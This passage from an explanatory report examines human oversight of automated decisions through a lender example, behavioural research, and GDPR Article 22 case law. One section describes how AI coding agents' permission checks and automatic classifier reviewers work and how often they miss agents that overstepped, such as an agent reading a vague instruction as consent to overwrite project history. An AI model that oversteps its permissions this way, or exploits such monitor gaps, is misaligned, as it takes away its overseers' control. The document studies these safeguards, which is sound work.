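where M(b) is the full cost of adding one more case when b are already waiting, including the delay to later ones. If an error costs €100 and the model is right 80 per cent of the time at that level, the left side is €20. With an empty queue M(b) might be €10, so the question goes to an expert. With a long queue it might be €30, and the model's answer goes out instead. When the queue is full, every answer goes out.

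Under a rule like this, a lender could treat two identical loan applications differently because one arrived in the morning and the other in the afternoon. The rule is efficient on average, but I doubt many lenders would want to explain the difference to an applicant. Saketos and colleagues also assume that the experts are always right, so their rule accounts for congestion but not for the weak reviewers that learning to defer was meant to handle.

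### Approval, veto, sampling and appeal

A review queue is one of several ways to involve people in decisions at run time. The designs differ most in what happens if nobody acts.

| Design | When a person can act | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of every case | Before any outcome | The case waits |
| Review queue | Before the outcome, for referred cases | Referred cases wait and the rest go out |
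| Veto window | During a fixed delay | The outcome takes effect |
| Sampling after release | Afterwards, for randomly chosen cases | The outcome stands |
| Appeal on request | Afterwards, if the applicant asks | The outcome stands |

When every case needs approval, the process stops at an approval gate until a person agrees to the outcome. The lender's ten reviewers would have 29 seconds per application. A veto window removes this bottleneck by holding each refusal for, say, 24 hours and then sending it unless an officer objects. On a busy day, all the refusals may go out without an officer looking at them.

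The designs also differ in what a person can change. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) covers only run-time set-ups and sorts them by the effect of the human's input. In trivial monitoring, the person can only stop the process, like a driver who may accept or reject the one route that a navigation system offers. In an endpoint action, the person's answer becomes the result, as when the driver picks from several routes. In an involved interaction, the person and the machine work on the problem in turns, so the driver helps to shape the route from the start. A veto is trivial monitoring, while a loan officer who can turn a refusal into an approval performs an endpoint action. A veto is easier for the reviewer, who has to recognise a bad outcome but needn't find a better one, though it can't get a refused applicant a loan.

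Sampling takes little enough time that reviewers can use it to check decisions the queue misses. If they check a random 1 per cent of the 9,500 automatic decisions, they read 95 files, which takes two reviewers most of a day at 9.6 minutes a file. With 650 errors among the 9,500, the sample would contain six or seven on average. That is useful evidence that something is wrong with the model, but it does very little for the other 640 or so applicants whose decisions were wrong. An appeal, by contrast, can correct the case of the person who brings it, but the lender learns little from appeals about people who don't know they can appeal or have given up.

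Content moderation is the best-known deployed example of a review queue. In 2020, Mozannar and Sontag described how Facebook and other platforms used an algorithm to filter out content that was easy to recognise as inappropriate and had human moderators screen the rest. In the system they describe, moderators never see the posts the algorithm was surest about, so someone whose harmless post it removed by mistake would depend on sampling or an appeal. An abusive post that stays up until a moderator reaches it can do most of its harm in the meantime, whereas a loan application does no damage while it waits.

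### How AI agents ask for permission

An AI agent raises the same problem many times within one task. Suppose the lender has an agent answer applicants' emails. It reads files, drafts letters and occasionally tries to change a loan record. Each step is a tool call, a request to run a piece of software.

In its developer guide, OpenAI describes approvals as "the human-in-the-loop path for tool calls", which is the run-time sense of the phrase. The developer marks a tool as needing approval, such as the guide's example of a tool that cancels a customer's order. When the model calls the tool, the run pauses until a person approves or rejects the call. Other sample code from OpenAI shows how to save the paused run to a file and resume it later, even in a different process. The lender's agent could therefore stop on Friday evening before reversing a refusal and continue after an officer approves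 the change on Monday.

An agent that needed approval for every step would save little time, so developers use three kinds of filter to reduce the number of prompts. A sandbox is a closed-off area where the agent can work without asking. An allow-list names actions or destinations that need no approval. When its own staff use Codex, OpenAI allows the internet addresses it expects the agent to need, blocks those it does not want, and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. The newest filter is an automatic reviewer, a second model that answers the prompt in the person's place.

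*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the combined effect with figures from OpenAI's internal use. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted the user under manual approval. The automatic reviewer approved 713 and denied 7. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask after the other three, so a person answered three questions instead of 720. In tests with synthetic cases, the reviewer correctly denied 90.3 per cent of actions in which an agent had gone too far on its own initiative. Trębacz and colleagues warn that the reviewer offers no guarantee of security and cannot monitor what an agent does inside the sandbox.

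According to OpenAI's documentation, approval requests in Codex go to the user unless someone turns on the automatic reviewer. Even then, a few requests still go to the user, such as those for permission to operate another application on the computer. If the automatic reviewer times out, the action does not run, whereas with a veto window the action goes ahead unless someone objects in time.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has gone further with its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced in August that a classifier would replace most prompts for new sessions on its individual and team plans. By the time of its current documentation, Anthropic had made this the starting mode on every plan for interactive terminal sessions. An action passes through the checks in a fixed order:

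1. The user's own rules come first. They can allow an action, forbid it or require a prompt.
2. If no rule applies, reading files and editing them in the project folder go ahead.
3. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier. If it blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and can try another way.
4. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the prompts to the user return.

Auto mode ignores allow-rules so broad that they would let almost any command skip the classifier. Users often wrote such rules in response to constant prompts, and by June 2026 nearly half of active command-line users had written allow-rules by hand. Users can still choose manual approval, and the documentation warns against relying on auto mode instead of reviewing sensitive operations.

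Anthropic justified the change partly by a trial in which the classifier blocked 89 per cent of planted dangerous commands and paid testers caught 13.6 per cent. It also cited approval fatigue, since users approved 97 per cent of individual prompts. The same users rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude showed them before starting work. Plans may contain more to object to, but they also give the reviewer context that a single command lacks. Mitchell and colleagues similarly recommend batch review, in which the agent finishes a logical unit of work and then shows all its changes together.

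An automatic reviewer has the same threshold problem as the lender. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an early version with two stages, a fast filter that leaned towards blocking and a slower check of whatever the filter flagged. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic staff's agents, the filter alone blocked 8.5 per cent of the harmless ones, and adding the second stage cut this to 0.4 per cent. But on 52 real actions in which Claude had overstepped, the second stage raised the share missed from 6.6 to 17 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated a vague instruction as consent. For example, asking an agent to clean up a proposed code change does not give it permission to overwrite the project's history.

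### When a correction becomes training data

Those 52 actions came partly from sessions in which an Anthropic employee had refused permission. Each refusal stopped an action and later became a test case that engineers used to tune the filter, though the employee may have meant only to protect one project.

A simpler version of this needs no training. Many permission prompts offer an option such as "don't ask again", which approves the current action and sets a rule for later ones. With one click, the user both decides a case and changes the system, but probably gives it only as much thought as the single case needs.

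When an officer at the lender overturns a refusal, that decision settles the applicant's case and may also be used as an example for the scoring model's next version. The same decision can be used to update the referral rule. Saketos and colleagues built a system that does this by using completed reviews to measure how accurate the language model is at each confidence level, without changing the model.

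Reviews produce unbalanced training data. If it refers 5 per cent of cases, the lender collects 500 reviews a day, or roughly 125,000 in a working year, all from the uncertain band and none from the cases that the software released. Saketos and colleagues show that if early results make a confidence level look better than it is, the system can stop referring cases at that level, so the reviews that would have revealed the mistake never take place. They address this by starting from a pessimistic estimate of the model's accuracy, so that the system keeps referring cases until it has enough evidence to stop. Reviewing a random sample of released cases would help the lender in the same way.

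Confirmations need more careful handling than corrections. An officer who overturns a score usually has a reason, but one who confirms it may have studied the file or just clicked, and the log looks the same either way. If the engineer treats every confirmation as a correct label, the model partly learns from its own earlier output. Mitchell and colleagues think approvals can be part of an oversight system only if someone checks them against an independent measure of review quality. One such check is to plant known errors in the queue and see who catches them. They add that this is also workplace surveillance, and that an employer could reuse the results to judge staff.

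The most useful correction for training is a reviewer's approval of a loan the model would have refused, because the lender eventually finds out whether the borrower repays instead of having to guess.

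## How well human reviewers catch machine errors

An officer who reviews the scoring model's decisions is there to detect errors, so it makes sense to measure the officer as engineers measure any other detector. When the model is wrong, the officer either overturns its decision (a hit) or lets the error through (a miss). When the model is right, the officer either leaves the decision alone or wrongly overturns it (a false alarm). The hit rate h is the share of wrong decisions that the officer overturns, and the false-alarm rate f is the share of right ones. If the model's own error rate is e and there are only two possible outcomes, the error rate after review is

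e(1 − h) + (1 − e)f

The first term is the errors the officer missed, and the second is the errors the officer added.

### How review can make a good model worse

The lender's model gets 800 of a day's 10,000 applications wrong. Suppose that officers review all 10,000, catch 60 per cent of the errors and overturn 10 per cent of the correct decisions. They fix 480 wrong decisions but make 920 correct ones wrong. This raises the number of wrong decisions from 800 to 1,240 and lowers accuracy from 92 to 87.6 per cent.

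The same officers would improve a worse model, or a queue that holds only the cases where this one is least certain.

| Cases reviewed | Model's errors | Errors corrected | Correct decisions overturned | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 800 | 480 | 920 | 1,240 |
| All 10,000, worse model | 3,000 | 1,800 | 700 | 1,900 |
| The 500 least certain | 150 | 90 | 35 | 95 |

The last row is probably generous, because cases that confuse a model are often hard for people too.

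Review reduces the number of errors only if h/f is greater than (1 − e)/e. These officers are six times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a right one, so their h/f is 6. That is enough when the model is wrong 30 per cent of the time, where the threshold is 2.3, but not when it is wrong 8 per cent of the time, where the threshold rises to 11.5. If the lender improved its model until it was wrong 1 per cent of the time, h/f would have to exceed 99 for review to reduce errors.

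This analysis counts every error equally. With the costs used earlier, a default costs the lender nine times as much as turning away a good customer, so officers who mainly stopped bad loans could save the lender money even if they made more mistakes in total.

### Automation bias, anchoring and lost skill

Automation bias, which Article 14 of the AI Act mentions by name, is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, describes two forms of it. An omission error is a failure to act because the system gave no alert, as when an officer overlooks a forged bank statement that the software did not flag. A commission error is following the system's advice against the evidence, as when an officer refuses an applicant whose payslips contradict the score. Experts make both kinds of error,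 and training reduces the bias but does not remove it.

Anchoring makes the problem worse. According to Mitchell and colleagues, people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. The lender could hide the score and prompt the officer to write down a provisional decision first. Green considers such prompts promising, though they take time that a reviewer with 2.4 minutes per case doesn't have.

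Reviewers also lose the skill they need for review, as Bainbridge warned process operators would. Mitchell and her co-authors cite evidence of the same decline in people who use AI for long periods, and add that people who learn a task with AI may never acquire the skill. An officer hired after the model's launch may never have judged an application without its help.

Reviewers are more likely to miss errors when errors are rare, because they get little practice at recognising them and have little reason to expect one in the next file. If the model is right 99 times in 100, a reviewer who approves every file without reading it is right just as often.

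People can also trust a machine too little. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to forgive a machine's mistakes less readily than a person's, and it leads people to reject good advice. Telling officers to be more sceptical is therefore a weak remedy, because they will probably overturn more right decisions as well as more wrong ones unless they get better at telling the two apart.

Green found little support for the idea that explaining a model's output helps reviewers catch its errors, and cites studies in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more. In an experiment described in The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations even with an explanation and several rounds of practice.

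### Green and Chen's experiments on risk scores

In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) tested how people use a risk score in decisions about whether to release defendants before trial. They built the score from US court records to predict whether a released defendant would be rearrested or fail to appear. They recruited members of the public through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and paid them more for accurate predictions. The 554 participants who passed the attention and comprehension checks each read 25 profiles and estimated how likely each defendant was to do either. One randomly chosen group also saw the score.

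The score was mediocre. Given one defendant who had broken the terms of release and one who had not, it ranked the right one as riskier about 67 per cent of the time. People who saw the score still predicted less accurately than the score alone. Those with more confidence in their performance tended to do worse, and participants' opinions of the score's accuracy were unrelated to its actual accuracy. Participants also used the score differently depending on the defendant's race. When it suggested a higher risk, it raised their predictions 25.9 per cent more strongly for black defendants than for white ones. They were also 36.4 per cent more likely to predict a higher risk than the score did if the defendant was black.

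A second experiment is closer to the lender's situation. In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen added loan applications and tried several ways of presenting the score. Nearly every version made people more accurate than they were without the score. But participants could not judge the score's accuracy in any version, or rely on it more when it was more reliable, and racial bias appeared in every version. A score can therefore improve a loan officer's decisions even if the officer is bad at catching its errors.

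Neither experiment used judges or loan officers, but there is some evidence from real courts. Kentucky made risk scores compulsory in pretrial decisions in 2011, and the tool recommended immediate release without a money payment for 90 per cent of defendants. Green and Chen recount that the actual rate rose only slightly, to 35 per cent, and then fell back, so judges were clearly not deferring to the tool. We can't tell from the release rate alone whether they were wrong, since a judge may know things the tool leaves out, but Green cites evidence from several US jurisdictions that judges' departures from such scores tended to be harsher on black defendants.

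Green and Chen (2020), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, raise the possibility that a risk score also makes officials more attentive to risk at the expense of other values. A loan officer who sees a default probability on every file could similarly come to give less weight to an applicant's reasons for a missed payment.

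### The meta-analyses by Vaccaro and colleagues

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The pooled measure, Hedges' g, is the difference between two average performances, measured in standard deviations.

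People working with AI outperformed people working alone, with a medium to large effect size of 0.64. But they did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone, with an effect size of 0.23 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

The average combines two opposite results. The combination beat both people and the AI by 0.46 when people were better at the task, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. One research team used the same experimental design for several tasks, and two of them illustrate the difference. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the software was right 73 per cent of the time, people 55 per cent and the combination 69 per cent. So for every 100 reviews, people made four more of the software's right answers wrong than they made wrong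 answers right. In classifying pictures of birds, the software was also right 73 per cent of the time, but people were right 81 per cent of the time and the combination 90 per cent. People must therefore have corrected at least 17 of the software's 27 errors per 100 pictures, or 63 per cent of them. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves.

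When the AI outperformed people, the two together still beat people alone by 0.74 and did worse only than the AI alone. This result doesn't support the inference by Wilson and colleagues that improving a model may lead to poorer outcomes. The comparison with the AI alone also matters less where the law or a lender's own policy rules out leaving the decision to the AI.

In October 2026 the same team published a follow-up on generative AI (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*). It covered 420 papers and found that people working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.35. Almost all the papers are different from those in the first analysis, so the agreement between the two is reassuring. But AI agents did the searching and data extraction, and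 the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The follow-up also left out simple predictive models, so the 2024 analysis is the better guide for a lender.

Dividing the work between a person and the AI may help more than having the person check the AI's complete answer. The newer analysis linked some division of labour to better results, although other features of those experiments might explain the link. The earlier analysis found only three experiments that assigned separate sub-tasks to people and AI in advance. At the lender, the model might estimate the chance of default while an officer checks whether the documents are genuine.

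### The Joint Research Centre's test of discrimination

Reviewers may be there to prevent unfair decisions as well as inaccurate ones. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this in an experiment with professionals. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes the experiment in detail.

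First, 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany did two tasks. In one, they added up numbers against the clock. In the other, they received a loan of 100 units of experimental money, which grew to 300, and chose how much to pay back. The researchers used the results to train two kinds of model. The "generic" models used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans, while the "fair" models used neither. Then 1,411 human resources and banking professionals chose whom to hire or lend to from 12 pairs of these participants. Some professionals worked without a model, some with the fair model and others with the generic one. The bankers' pay depended on how much one of the people they chose had paid back.

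The researchers warned participants that relying on the generic model could lead them to discriminate, but participants followed it as often as the fair model. Those who worked alone favoured women, while those who used the generic model favoured men, and participants also discriminated against Italians. The fair model removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias.

These professionals rejected much of the model's advice, partly to suit their own preferences. Even when the model graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, although following the advice would have earned most of them more. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion. The discriminatory model still changed whom the participants chose.

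Participants' pay rewarded performance and not fairness, so the experiment can't show what reviewers would do if an employer trained and paid them to look for discrimination. In follow-up interviews and workshops, participants put their company's interests above their own view of fairness and asked for better guidance on when to override the AI.

### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue sets in when people get so many permission requests that they stop paying close attention to what they approve. The best measured evidence comes from Claude Code, where the 97 per cent approval rate mentioned earlier was up from the 93 per cent reported in an early Anthropic post.

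An approval rate alone can't show that reviewers are careless, because if 97 per cent of an agent's requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer approves 97 per cent of them. The planted commands in the Anthropic trial give a better measure. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6 per cent of these commands overall, refusing about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

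People stopped only six commands that Anthropic's classifier would have allowed. Adding human approval as a second layer of protection would therefore have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943 out of 1,053.

The trial has limits. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. Anthropic published the results to support a change to its product, and gave no false-alarm rate for the testers. Its data from real use are consistent with the trial's results. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. But users choose the mode themselves, so differences in their work could explain some of the gap.

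### The Swedish mammography trial

The strongest evidence for combining people with AI comes from breast screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers and colleagues, January 2026) reports a randomised trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden. In one group, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is usual. In the other, software gave each mammogram a risk score and marked suspicious areas on the images. Two radiologists read the mammograms with the highest scores, and one read the rest.

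Radiologists using the AI detected 80.5 per cent of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 per cent without it, and did not raise more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12 per cent less common, but the difference was not statistically significant. Interim results had shown that the AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44 per cent.

Several features of screening suit this arrangement. The software decided how many radiologists would read a mammogram, but a radiologist read every one, whereas the lender's software refused some applications automatically. The radiologist could look for a tumour in the image, while a loan officer has to predict whether a borrower will repay. Cancer is rare among screened women, but sorting by risk puts more of the cases in the group that gets a second reader. A biopsy or later diagnosis usually shows whether the radiologist was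 right, which lets radiologists learn from their mistakes.

The trial compared radiologists using AI with radiologists working without it. Its result supports combining the two, and fits the gains over people alone in the meta-analyses, but the trial didn't measure how often radiologists caught the software's errors. Child welfare provides more direct evidence from outside the laboratory. Green cites an evaluation of a screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which found that staff were able to override many of the algorithm's errors.

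### Green's proposal

Green read 41 policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms, 23 of them proposed or enacted laws. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stress human discretion, and seven require human input to be "meaningful". Green concluded that most research contradicts the documents' shared assumption that people can provide this oversight.

The second criticism is that such policies make bad systems look acceptable and shift the blame to junior staff. Detroit police arrested a man because of a plainly wrong facial recognition match. The police chief blamed poor detective work, although by the chief's own account the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. *Putting a Human in the Loop* (Oxford Law Blogs, 2024) describes an experiment in which adding a human increased the uptake of automated decision-making and reduced its accuracy.

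Green proposes requiring an institution to justify the whole arrangement of human and algorithm, in two stages, before using it. Green does not want governments to remove the human and let the algorithm decide.

1. The agency explains in writing why an algorithm belongs in this decision at all. Some uses are off limits however accurate the system is. For the rest, the case for an algorithm weakens as the need for individual discretion grows and strengthens with the algorithm's proven reliability. If people are to oversee it, the agency must show by experiment that they can, normally with laypeople first and then with practitioners, and must plan to monitor them afterwards.
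2. The public or an elected body reviews the justification, and the agency may not use the algorithm until it is approved.

Anyone who wants to rely on human oversight must show that it works. Walter (2023), in a policy brief on the AI Act, similarly argues that human overseers should be used only where there is proof that they prevent harm in that particular case.

One objection is that Green judges oversight mostly by its results. *Better together*, an article on fairness in the AI Act, draws on rulings of the EU's Court of Justice that link human intervention to a decision's fairness. A loan applicant may reasonably want to explain a missed payment to a person, even if that person predicts defaults no better than the model. Green accepts that some decisions need individual judgement, but would reply that a reviewer who can't exercise it only appears to give the applicant a hearing.

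The evidence could also change. Green calls the scope for improving oversight "an open empirical question", and the Swedish trial shows that a well-designed combination of human and machine can achieve a lot. Both are reasons to test each arrangement, as the proposal requires, rather than assume that every reviewer will fail.

The practical objections are harder to answer. Green wrote for public agencies, and a private lender has no electorate to approve its plans. A regulator could approve them instead, but a regulator with hundreds of long reports to review might also start approving them without scrutiny. The tests would also go out of date whenever the lender retrained its model. Refused applicants leave no repayment record, so testing officers on old files would show very little about whether they can recognise a wrongful refusal.

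## Article 22 of the GDPR and decisions made by machine alone

Green would require an institution to prove that its reviewers catch errors before relying on their review. Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, addresses the more basic question of whether a person took part in the decision at all. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if that decision has legal effects for them or "similarly significantly affects" them.

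### What counts as a solely automated decision

The leading judgment on Article 22 is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which most lawyers call *SCHUFA* after the German credit agency involved. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) set out three conditions for Article 22 to apply. There must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects.

The GDPR does not define "decision". The Court read the word broadly because, under recital 71, which explains the article, a decision "may include a measure", and the recital gives the "automatic refusal of an online credit application" as an example. The lender's automatic refusals closely match that example. An automatic approval probably counts too, since it leads to a contract, though few borrowers will challenge one. Sending a file to the review queue probably doesn't count, because it only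 delays the outcome.

Whether a decision is solely automated depends on what people do before it takes effect. The run-time designs described earlier therefore fare differently.

| Design | Does Article 22 apply to the lender's decision? |
|---|---|
| Approval of every case | No, if the officer really decides |
| Review queue | Not to referred cases that an officer really decides, but it does apply to the rest |
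| Veto window | Yes, unless an officer examined the case during the delay |
| Sampling after release | Yes |
| Appeal on request | Yes, and the appeal can serve as one of the safeguards the article requires |

Article 22 therefore covers the 9,500 applications a day that the lender's officers don't review, however carefully they read the other 500. The right belongs to each applicant, so the lender can't rely on its average level of human involvement.

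Although the article is worded as a right, the CJEU held that it lays down "a prohibition in principle", which a company can breach even if nobody invokes it. The lender therefore needs to know which exception covers its automated decisions before it makes the first one.

### The three exceptions

Article 22(2) permits a solely automated decision in three situations:

- The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person.
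- EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down suitable safeguards.
- The person has given explicit consent.

Most lenders would look first to the contract exception, but its requirement that the automated decision be "necessary" is hard to apply. Officers could decide all 10,000 applications, but at 9.6 minutes each, the lender would need 200 officers instead of ten. It is unclear whether that makes automation necessary or just much cheaper.

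The Article 29 Working Party, which brought together the EU's national data protection authorities until 2018, interpreted necessity narrowly in its guidelines on automated decisions. It expected a company to consider whether a less intrusive method would work. However, it accepted that high volume could make automation necessary, and gave the example of an employer who receives tens of thousands of applications for one job. By that reasoning, the lender has a reasonable argument, but a credit union with 40 applications a day would struggle to make it.

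Consent is hard to rely on. The GDPR's general rules require it to be freely given, and an applicant who can only get a loan by consenting has little freedom to refuse. A lender that relied on consent would need to offer another route, perhaps a slower one, in which a loan officer decides.

Article 22(4) adds a restriction for sensitive data, such as data about health, religion or ethnic origin. A decision under any of the exceptions may use such data only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. Both cases also require suitable safeguards. This could surprise a lender, because bank statements show payments to clinics and churches.

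### A person before the decision and a person after it

When a lender relies on contract or consent, Article 22(3) requires it to offer applicants at least human intervention, a chance to express their point of view, and a way to contest the decision. For decisions that a national law authorises, the article asks only for "suitable measures", but the CJEU held that these must include the same three rights. The court listed them in addition to sound statistical methods and precautions against errors and discrimination, so a lender with a well-built model must still offer human intervention.

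Under Article 22, an officer who really makes the original decision thus takes the case outside the article, while one who intervenes afterwards provides a remedy within it, and the original decision is still solely automated. Lawyers and engineers could both call either officer a human in the loop, in the run-time sense. But a lender that confuses the two may think its appeals desk takes its decisions outside the article, when the desk only supplies a safeguard and the lender still needs an exception.

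The two roles also require very different numbers of staff. Suppose that 4,000 of the 9,500 automatic outcomes are refusals. Reading all of those files beforehand, at 9.6 minutes each, would take 80 officers. If the lender instead waits for requests, it would need only five officers, assuming that 2 per cent of refused applicants ask for human review and each review takes half an hour. No one would review the other 3,920 refusals, and some of those will be mistakes.

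Having a person review a case before the decision can leave an applicant with fewer rights. An applicant refused by software can demand human intervention under Article 22(3), but one refused by an officer can't, because the article no longer applies. This is fair if the officer studied the file. If the officer only clicked "confirm", the applicant has lost that right without getting a real review, and the lender has avoided the rules with a few seconds' work. The law therefore needs a way to tell whether the officer actually reviewed the case.

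### The Working Party's criteria

The usual test comes from the Working Party's guidelines. A person's involvement must be meaningful and more than a token gesture, and a company cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. If staff routinely apply automatically generated profiles to people without any real influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated. The European Data Protection Board, which replaced the Working Party in 2018, endorsed the guidelines. They do not bind courts, but regulators and companies use them widely.

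The guidelines look for three things in the person who reviews a decision.

The reviewer must have the authority to change the decision. A loan officer who can mark a refusal as doubtful but can't approve the loan lacks this authority. An officer who has it formally may still lack it in practice, for instance if every override needs a manager's signature and counts against a monthly target.

The reviewer must be competent to judge the case. At the lender, this would include knowing how to read a bank statement and what the score can and can't predict. A temporary worker trained only to click "confirm" would not qualify.

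The reviewer must look at all the data relevant to the decision. An officer who sees only "12 per cent, decline" has no data to check the model's answer against. The reviewer also needs enough time. If an officer had to approve every case, each would get 29 seconds, and nobody can read a few months of bank transactions that quickly.

Under the guidelines, the officer who intervenes afterwards also needs authority and capability, and must thoroughly assess the relevant data, including anything new that the applicant supplies. An appeal would not meet this standard if the lender only ran the same application through the same model again, because no person would have assessed anything.

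These criteria concern the reviewer's position and method, and an officer could meet all of them without catching many errors. A lender can therefore comply with the guidelines and still fail the test Green proposes. It could also pass Green's test but breach the guidelines, if its officers improve decisions on average but confirm most of them without opening the file. The criteria are hard to check from outside, since a log doesn't show what an officer read. Courts have faced this problem, notably in the Dutch cases about Uber and Ola drivers.

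### The SCHUFA judgment

All this assumes that one company both calculates the score and makes the decision. Often a credit agency calculates the score and a bank makes the decision, and each can claim that the other is responsible.

A lender refused a loan to the claimant, called OQ in the judgment, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. SCHUFA calculates the probability of future behaviour, such as repaying a loan, from how people with similar characteristics have behaved. OQ asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held and to erase some that were allegedly wrong. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its methods in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its contractual partners made the actual decisions.

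OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the German state of Hesse in October 2018. The commissioner rejected the complaint in 2020, and OQ appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. The court asked the CJEU whether calculating the score was itself an automated decision.

On 7 December 2023 the Court held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if a bank "draws strongly" on the score. It found the term "decision" broad enough to include a calculation of creditworthiness. The processing was automated because SCHUFA was profiling, which the GDPR defines as using automated processing to evaluate a person. The Wiesbaden court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The Court concluded that a score a bank relies on this heavily plays a determining role and significantly affects the applicant.

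The Court supported this reading by arguing that the alternative would leave a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would not owe the applicant an explanation under Article 15(1)(h), which gives people "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. The bank might owe one but generally couldn't provide it, because it doesn't know how the agency calculates scores. The requirements of Article 22 would also not apply to the score, even though it largely settled the outcome. By treating the score as a decision, the Court placed these duties on the agency, which has the information.

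Article 22 therefore prohibits such scoring unless an exception applies. The Wiesbaden court thought that only section 31 of Germany's federal data protection act could supply one. That section requires a scientifically recognised statistical method and forbids scores based on address data alone. However, it regulates only the use of scores, not their calculation, so the court seriously doubted that it was enough. The CJEU left that question to the Wiesbaden court. It added that a national law can't authorise scoring that breaks the GDPR's general rules on lawful processing, and that SCHUFA would breach the prohibition if it had no valid legal basis.

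For anyone who hopes to satisfy the law by putting a person at the end of the process, the most important part of the judgment is that the Court focused on how much the outcome depended on the score. It didn't examine whether a bank employee signed the refusal. A bank could assign a loan officer to every file, and the agency's score could still be an automated decision if the officers nearly always followed it.

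### Difficulties with the ruling

"Draws strongly" has no threshold. Suppose two banks buy the same score. One refuses 98 of every 100 applicants who score below a certain level, while the other reads their bank statements and refuses 60. The agency does the same calculation for both, yet it has probably taken a decision about the first bank's applicants and perhaps not about the second's. Its legal position depends on how its customers use the score, which it may not know and can't easily control. It could ask them to promise not to rely too heavily on the score, but that would be hard to verify and odd to ask of a paying customer.

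The reasoning on automation is also brief. The Court treated the requirement that a decision be "solely" automated as met because the score came from automated profiling. This is logical if the score is the decision, since nobody at SCHUFA weighs each case. But the person who might have exercised judgement works at the bank, and the Court considered the bank's conduct only when assessing the score's effects. The Court therefore replaced the question of human involvement with one of influence, without much discussion of how the two relate.

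Human intervention is harder to arrange when an agency calculates the score and a bank grants the loan. Only an employee of the agency can correct a wrong entry and recalculate the score, and only an officer at the bank can grant the loan, so an applicant might have to persuade both. The exceptions in Article 22 are also hard for an agency to use. It normally has no contract with the people it scores and may not have their consent, so it depends on national law.

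But if a score never counted as a decision, a bank could buy its judgement from an agency, have an employee confirm it, and leave the applicant with no explanation from anyone. That seems worse than an unclear threshold, which courts can clarify over time.

The ruling's reach is less certain. The formal answer covers credit agencies whose scores go to third parties. The same reasoning would probably apply to a company that sells employers scores for job applicants. The lender in the running example built its own model, so it has the information an applicant would ask for and the gap does not arise. If its officers follow the model's score almost automatically, the Working Party's rule against token involvement leads more directly to the same result.

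Regulators have acted against automated credit decisions since the SCHUFA judgment. In 2025, Austria's data protection authority ruled against KSV1870, a similar credit agency.

### What an applicant must be told

OQ knew the score but not how it had been calculated, which made it hard to challenge. The Court of Justice dealt with this problem in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check found the customer's finances too weak. The customer asked the credit agency to explain the result.

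The Court held that the agency had to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's personal data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed account of every step in the calculation is enough, because most people could not understand either. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different personal data would have changed the result.

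Suppose the lender's software refuses an applicant with an estimated default risk of 25 per cent. If the lender writes only that it considered "your financial history and other factors", the applicant has nothing to dispute. It would be better to explain that the model counted a missed loan payment in March, and that without it the estimate would have been 7 per cent, below the 10 per cent cut-off. The applicant could then send the receipt if they had paid on time. If they had missed the payment because of a hospital stay, they could explain that, and an officer could decide whether to reverse the refusal.

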